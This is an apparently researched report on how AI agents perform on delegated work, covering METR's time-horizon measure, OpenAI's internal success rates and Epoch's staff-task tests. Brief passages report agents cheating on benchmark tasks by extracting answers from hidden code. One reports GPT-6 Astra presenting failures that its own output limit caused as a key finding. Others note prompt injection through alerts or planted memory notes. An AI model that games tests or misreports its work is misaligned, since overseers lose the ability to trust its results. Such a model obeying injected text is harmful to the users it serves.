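Vendors restrict this kind of work more than the other kinds. In August, Zapier reported that the browser in ChatGPT Work could not log in to websites or make payments, which rules out many errands a person would want to delegate. Zapier sells connections between ChatGPT and other services, so it benefits if customers find the browser insufficient, but the restriction is sensible. Codex can keep using a Mac after the screen locks. As precautions, according to Kosuke, the permission is short-lived, the displays stay covered, and the computer locks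 again if anybody touches it.

In July, OpenAI announced that it would wind down Atlas, its separate web browser with a built-in agent. It had moved the browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser. The move fits a plan, which heise online reported in April, to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in a single program.

### Work that starts on a schedule or after an event

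The agents in this group differ from the others mainly in how they start. Anthropic recommends its scheduled tasks for work that is repeatable and has a clear outcome, and several of its examples start in response to an event instead of at a set time. For instance, when a company's website starts producing errors, the monitoring software can send the alert to Claude Code. The agent looks up where the error occurred, compares that with recent code changes and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix, which the engineer on duty can work from.

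To set this up, a person supplies a prompt, a repository and a secret key that identifies the monitoring software. The alert's text is labeled untrusted, and the agent acts on it only if the saved prompt contains an instruction to do so. Without this restriction, anyone who stole the key could send the agent new instructions. Anthropic also limits how many events can start a run each hour and drops any above the limit, so some events can go unanswered during a burst, when a team may most need help.

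Programmers have used timers to start scripts since the 1970s, and workflow tools have long allowed rules such as "when an invoice arrives, save it in this folder". An agent can also judge what has arrived, so a ChatGPT customer can ask for a notification when a package has been delivered without specifying which email would prove it. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, such monitoring tasks can draw on earlier runs and stop when they meet an end condition.

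OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* suggests doing a recurring task once in an ordinary chat and correcting the result before scheduling it. In its example, ChatGPT prepares meeting briefs from the user's calendar and related emails, with links to the sources. Supervising the first run closely is a good habit with any agent because one correction then improves all the later runs, but it won't catch cases that first come up weeks later.

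The documented limits are fairly tight for something that sounds like a tireless assistant:

- Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day and may have three active tasks. Paid plans allow hourly runs and up to 15 tasks.
- New emails, messages in the chat service Slack and activity on pull requests can start a task on most paid plans. These tasks share a limit of 30 runs an hour, although ChatGPT may group several events into one run.
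- If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it.
- A run can use up part of the customer's allowance even when it finds nothing to report.

Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may also create a weekly update task that the user didn't ask for, which continues until the user pauses or deletes it. In the healthcare version of ChatGPT, event-triggered tasks are off by default, and OpenAI forbids using them with protected patient information.

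According to Anthropic, a local task in Claude's desktop app starts only while the app is open and the computer is awake, but a cloud task runs even when the computer is off. The cloud task needs a working connection to GitHub, the website that stores the code. If the connection expires, Claude Code skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. Other vendors sell simpler versions, such as Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks*, which runs office tasks at fixed intervals from daily to yearly. The user must confirm each schedule before it takes effect.

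Cursor's *Automations* covers the widest range of events, including messages, new bug reports and alerts about failures. Some automations need no code, only access to services such as Slack. Each can keep notes for its next run, but Cursor warns that hostile input could plant a misleading note that affects later runs. Ordinary scheduled scripts rarely had this risk because they didn't rewrite their own instructions.

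Cursor also offers an agent that assigns pull requests to reviewers and can approve low-risk changes itself. If another agent wrote the change, it can be approved before any person has read it. The team's rules for the repository determine whether that approval is enough to merge the change.

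## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

OpenAI's claim that Codex can work for days describes how long it runs, but a slow or confused agent can also run for days. The best-known measure of long tasks, METR's 50% time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people. It is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The number depends on which people METR timed, which tasks it chose and what curve it fitted to the results. By spring 2026, the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, so the estimates had become very uncertain.

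### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's main set of tasks has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, somebody estimates it.
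2. METR puts the model in a harness and has it attempt each task, usually six to eight times, up to a limit on time and tokens. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Software and staff look for cheating, and reviewers rescore the attempts where they find it.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. METR repeats the fit on many random selections of the tasks and attempts. The spread of the results gives a plausible range for the horizon.

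The curve in the third step is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human-time length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is one half. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. For each model separately, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less individually, so that 20 versions of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

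Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so at t = 1.5 hours the term β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Twelve hours is three doublings of 1.5 hours, so the logarithms differ by 3 and β is 1.39 / 3, or about 0.46. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.6.

The table compares this agent with one that has the same 50% horizon but a constant error rate, as in Ord's first model:

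| Human-time length of the task | METR's curve, β = 0.46 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 92% |
| 6 hours | 61% | 71% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 28% | 6% |

With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or 3.9 hours. In the example, it is only an eighth of the 50% horizon. The agent fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones than it would with a constant error rate.

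One reason may be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier set of tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore does not mean that an agent will eventually complete any task of that length if it keeps trying.

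### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many people who delegate work would rather know the 99% horizon, which is 44 seconds on the example's curve. METR has tasks that short, but not enough of them to measure such high reliability. If an agent is 99% reliable and attempts each of 100 tasks eight times, it should fail about eight of the 800 attempts. One faulty task that nobody can pass would double that number. METR also points out that very short tasks are hard to design and that reliable human times for them are hard to get.

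Another problem is that the curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, but agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks. An agent that fails one trivial task in 50 has no 99% horizon, although the formula will still produce one.

The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The example uses round numbers close to those for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for this model. Using 70 minutes instead of the example's 90 reduces the 99% horizon from 44 seconds to 19.

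### From March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. Agents did much worse on "messier" tasks, which are less clearly structured.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because of the choice of tasks. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. With only the software changed, o3's estimate on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes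 to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, although random variation between runs probably explains some of these differences.

Time horizons grew faster in early 2026 than Cotra, who works at METR, had expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was five hours. In early March, Cotra no longer stood by the forecast but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either. The plausible range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

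On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because a good estimate of the horizon requires enough tasks that the agent fails. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model can do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research and development projects lasting several weeks.

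On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than those in the old set. Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

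With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two doubling times METR had already calculated in January, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The growth is much faster than the first paper's trend, but not clearly faster than it was a year ago.

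| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
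| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

The values for 2023 and 2025 come from the January release. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to a quarter, so the true figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat lower. The last row uses the new tasks and is not strictly comparable with the others. METR doesn't test every model, and in May its chart still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

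### Tasks that need judgment

The time horizon covers work that a program can check. In a library migration, a program can check whether the code builds and the tests pass, but not whether the company should have migrated or whether another library would have been a better choice. Companies train models heavily on work with checkable answers, so models may improve faster on it than on other work.

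METR has therefore added tasks whose results need human judgment. One asks a model to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. They considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must therefore be lower than the standard for a test METR would use.

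In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) included a similar task among the five it gave Opus 5.5 in September, using a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Designing a test and rating an argument both take judgment, but designing a test also requires the model to come up with something worth doing.

In a third task, called Sunlight, an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report on it. METR (2026) used it in September on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had earlier seen Mythos 5 focus on the wrong measures of success and prioritize the wrong information on an open-ended research task. A person who reads only the finished report may not notice either mistake.

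The same assessments include a research task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Whether an idea worked can be checked by timing the training. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of its strong performance on this one. The assessment also relied on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to edit the published summary.

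METR's judgment tasks show that models have improved at such work, but not how fast. METR has only a few of these tasks, and the people who score the test designs all work there and know what it needs. A design that METR can't use might still be useful to somebody else. Faisal reports that METR's Matt Putz considers such tasks much harder to study, and especially to quantify. Nobody has a curve for them like the one for software tasks.

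### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs unattended. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write the code in one go.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do any job for a working day. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

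METR also bases its task times on people who are new to the work. A developer who has maintained a company's payment system for years may need 20 minutes to fix a fault that would take a freelancer a day, mostly because the freelancer has to learn how the system works. METR's times are closer to the freelancer's. The headline "a week's worth of human work" therefore means a self-contained technical task that would take a capable newcomer a week, and the agent fails such tasks about half the time. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell with task length as in the example above, its 80% horizon would be about five hours.

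In a long task, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, so a large amount of work is not necessarily a long task. METR explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once. Its example of a long task is fixing a complicated program with several faults, where each repair exposes another problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers what has already been tried.

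For the same reason, Asana's estimate that rewriting its tests by hand would take at least five years does not mean the agents that rewrote them have a five-year time horizon. Each test was a fairly small job, and several agents could work on different tests at once.

### How reliable the numbers are

Few of the test tasks are long, so a handful of results can change a model's horizon considerably. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Many of them were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which are the kind of work AI companies train their models on anyway. Training a model on similar tasks could raise its horizon without making it better at long work in general.

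METR has since tested part of this concern. About 15% of its tasks are public, so models might have seen them in training. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. This evidence addresses memorisation, but not the essay's point about training on similar tasks.

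The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. By METR's calculation, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. A task labelled as 20 hours may really take ten. The longest labels are more likely to be too high than too low, which raises the horizons of the best models.

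Another error has the opposite effect and makes the horizons too short. METR calculates a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts. This leaves out people who gave up or got the wrong answer, many of whom would have needed longer than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

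The fitted curve can also give a shorter 50% horizon when an agent's results improve. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length.

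METR compared several other curves by fitting each one with one family of tasks left out and then predicting the results for that family. The best predictions came from a curve with the same steepness for every model. For Opus 4.6, that curve implies a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different selection of tasks | Often up to a factor of two in either direction |
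| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; usually within 10% for others |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% higher |

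These effects should not be added up, because several overlap. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and its published ranges already account for that. The ranges do not include errors in the human times, and they became 14% wider when ErnestScribbler added those. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

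The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If every horizon were 40% too high, the doubling time would stay the same, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then have shorter time labels than they should, and the real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

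How cheating is scored can matter more than any of these choices, as it did in the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default, because an agent that extracts the expected answer from hidden code hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the agent might have succeeded without cheating, so the resulting horizon may be too low. METR also can't rescore cheating it doesn't detect.

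None of these corrections would show whether the horizon predicts how well agents perform at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the horizon greatly overstates their performance there.

### A test of computer use

Because METR's main tasks are mostly technical, a long-task test from another field is a useful comparison. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete work on a desktop computer, which may involve several programs. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports these results:

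| Model | Score on OSWorld 2.0 | Approximate runtime per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 40 minutes |

Both models did far better than Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 34% of a subset of the tasks even with Ma and colleagues' harness. The size of the gap is uncertain because the harnesses and tasks differ, but agents have clearly improved at desktop work as well as software work.

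The better model also took about half as long. Anyone who treated a longer runtime as a sign of greater ability would have ranked the worse model higher. OpenAI measured these times in simulations, so a customer's agent may be slower, for instance if it has to wait for a website to load or a person to approve an action.

A score of 72.6% can't be converted into a time horizon without timing people on the tasks and finding out how the agent's success rate changes with task length. An agent could score 72.6% by completing nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones, or by doing about equally well on both.

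## How agents perform on real delegated work

A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and usually a program that scores the result. At work, people give agents jobs they would otherwise do themselves, often described in a sentence or two, and judge the result afterwards. Agents do much worse under these conditions than their time horizons suggest. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time at work that would take a person a week. But in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them without further help.

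### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how people across the company's research organisation use coding agents. To estimate how often the agents succeed, OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcome of each task whose actual result it could determine. OpenAI also grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long each would have taken a person, whereas many of METR's tasks have measured human times.

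OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so its published success rate could be well above or below the true rate. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 57% (40 of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and longer tasks. But in the last six months of the data, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions probably rescued a failing run, while others may only have added a preference the researcher had forgotten to mention.

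In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention rate suggests that human direction is an important part of that definition.

In November, OpenAI published new estimates that count only tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

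| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures don't continue the September series, but the two publications together allow a rough estimate of how much a little help matters. If at least half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished unaided would be at most half of all successes. Agents would then have finished at least 70% of these tasks in total. A researcher who checks in once or twice may therefore get about twice as many finished tasks as one who never does.

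Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

Monitoring suits agents well because most of the information they need is in the logs and measurements. It may also be easier to score well on than it sounds. If nine in ten runs have no faults, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time but never catches a fault. The 79% figure would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many real faults the agents caught.

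### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise from March to October does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52%, even though the agents have not improved. That increase is about as large as the one OpenAI measured for two-to-four-hour tasks.

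The mix shifted in that direction. In September, OpenAI classified its coding agents' token use by type of research work. Token use had grown for every type since January, with notable increases in monitoring runs and technical help. High-level planning remained a very small share. However, token use doesn't measure the number of tasks, since a long monitoring job can use many tokens.

Other changes would lower the success rate. People who come to trust an agent give it harder work. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes only part of this effect, because three hours of routine repairs are easier than three hours on a fault that nobody understands.

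Customers show the same shift. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. The number of individual users who are not developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. New users bring different tasks and may describe them differently, so a company's average success rate could fall even as its agents got better at every kind of task.

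Separating the two effects would require having the March and October models attempt the same sample of real tasks under the same conditions. Without that comparison, it is still reasonable to believe that OpenAI's agents improved, since they also improved on fixed tests over this period, but the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show that their ability doubled.

Researchers at OpenAI also appear to be taking questions to agents that they used to take to colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped the sessions entirely. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers who kept getting bad answers from the agents would presumably have gone back to their colleagues, though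 these declines don't show that the answers were right.

Researchers interviewed for the November publication criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents now do more in research than carry out instructions.

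### Work held to an employee's standard

OpenAI sells the agents it measured and used its own software to judge them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has tested agents as a customer would, by giving them its own employees' work. In February, one of its senior researchers tried agents on tasks from his job, and the agents failed every task. Epoch then built a larger test with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects.

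Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results with a rubric listing what it would expect from a member of staff.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate a task.

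A score of 65% can sound better than it is. If a report has to meet ten requirements and has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real requirements are not independent, since a report that is good in one way tends to be good in others, but the average score is still a poor guide to how often the work is ready to use. A 65% score also doesn't mean that the agent saves 65% of the employee's time, because the agent may have met the easy requirements and left the hard ones.

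The worst fault that Hong and colleagues describe came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them.

Agents generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required picking up a style from examples or deciding which experiment was worth running. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but produced one with so much information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

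Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

That result partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, agents will keep failing the ones that remain, even as they take over more of the job. The tasks are also few and come from one organisation, whose standards for charts and research may be stricter than most.

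A larger test, the Remote Labor Index, covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives new results for it. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The agent succeeds only if the judges think its work would be at least as acceptable to a client.

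| Agent's model | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the test was released | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Here the projects are fixed in advance, so the rise cannot come from people delegating easier work. But the newer models also had a better harness, so the models don't account for all of the rise. A rate of 15.8% is also still low for anyone hoping to replace a freelancer. Many of these projects end in a video or a three-dimensional model, which coding agents rarely make. The rate would probably be higher for software projects alone.

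In the most open-ended of these tests, the agent has to come up with its own research idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's experiment, in which agents had to find a new training method that matched the gains from a recent one invented by people. The agents had never seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The paper's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The experiment sets a very high bar, because it compares agents with a single successful human idea, and most human attempts at such an idea would also fail.

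### Company data against benchmark trends

In a November essay, Ramez Naam quantifies the difference between how agents perform on tests and on real work. Naam uses OpenAI's November figures and comparable ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For each company, Naam calculates an 80% horizon from the company's own work and compares it with what benchmarks would predict.

Because METR has not tested every model, most of Naam's benchmark figures are METR horizons estimated from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For matched models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

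Naam also compares the companies with the most capable model as of September 1, which has an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 and 177 times Naam's central estimates for OpenAI and Google, respectively. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's figures point to an 80% horizon of roughly twelve minutes, even though the agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. One can draw METR's curve through the two October success rates by placing 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two task groups on a doubling scale. The curve reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. These two horizons are so far apart because the curve falls as gently as the example curve for Claude Opus 4.6 in the previous section.

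This calculation extends a line far beyond the two points that define it, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the 50% one. Errors in the estimated human times would make the 80% figure too low. If some one-hour tasks are placed in the four-hour group and vice versa, the two groups' success rates move closer together, which flattens the curve and shortens the calculated 80% horizon.

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: the ECI may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

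The first objection casts serious doubt on the largest ratios. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out early in the year, imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would be a 23-fold increase in little more than half a year, but even if horizons double every 3.6 months, that should take about 16 months. The rough figure of five hours for GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is easier to believe. It would make the ratios about 25 for OpenAI and 33 for Google, close to those Naam gets by matching the models. So the gap looks like a factor of tens, and the ratios above 100 mostly reflect inflated benchmark estimates.

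Impossible tasks could account for a good part of what remains. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change, or to make an idea work that cannot work. METR's tasks are built so that they can be solved. If 20% of the tasks at a company are impossible, no agent can reach 80% overall, and the 80% horizon does not exist. The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's October figures, on the assumption that a given share of the tasks in both groups was impossible, and shows the horizon for the tasks that could be done:

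| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks. Thirty percent seems high for tasks that researchers choose to hand over, but even at that share, the 50% horizon would be about a seventh of the work week GPT-6 Astra reaches on METR's tasks. If no tasks were impossible, it would be about an eighteenth.

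OpenAI's unaided figures are also stricter than METR's in one respect. Nobody interrupts an agent during a METR test, but OpenAI does not count a task as completed unaided if a researcher steps in. Some of the interrupted agents would have finished on their own, since people also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes.

Anthropic's released models are not ahead of its competitors'. In October, Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's staff tasks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index at that time, it tied with Gemini 4 Argon, three points behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have better models in internal use, but it has published less detailed data than OpenAI, which Naam sharply criticizes.

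Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. As The Rundown AI explains, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised it. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It doesn't measure how often people intervened, so the 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%.

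Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The published figures for March and October partly support this. By the same curve-drawing, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. That is slower than METR's recent estimates but faster than the seven-month doubling in its first paper.

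Agents at OpenAI are thus getting better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. This would happen if a fixed share of tasks failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing permission or an ambiguous request.

Most of Naam's case holds up against the objections. An agent's horizon on tests is a poor predictor of how long a task people can give it without supervision, and is probably off by a factor of about ten or more. The essay's title calls the most important charts in AI "wrong", which goes too far if it refers to METR's own measurements. The mistake is using the charts to forecast office work, which METR itself warns against.

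### Why delegated work goes worse

One reason agents fall short is that they lack context. A developer who hands over a library migration may know that a colleague tried the same upgrade in spring and why it failed, but none of this is in the code. In Epoch's test, the models fell short even when given the documents a new employee would get, though a new employee can also ask colleagues questions.

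Context may also distort the measurement. METR's task times come from people who are new to the work. If the estimates at OpenAI assume a researcher who knows the company's systems well, a "three-hour" task might take an outsider two days. The agent starts every session more or less as an outsider, so it would face a much longer task than the label suggests. This would explain part of the gap between company data and benchmarks even if the agent works equally well in both.

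It may also help explain the 25% for serving code. Such code has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit particular hardware and several other teams' systems. OpenAI's figures don't show which of these requirements causes the failures, but an engineer who has worked on the system for a year knows many of them without looking anything up.

Unclear goals are another cause. "Find out whether the new training method helps" leaves open what to measure, which models to compare and how large a difference would matter. People on the same team often agree on these points without discussing them. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. A better prompt can help, but whoever writes it may have to do the hardest part of the work for the agent.

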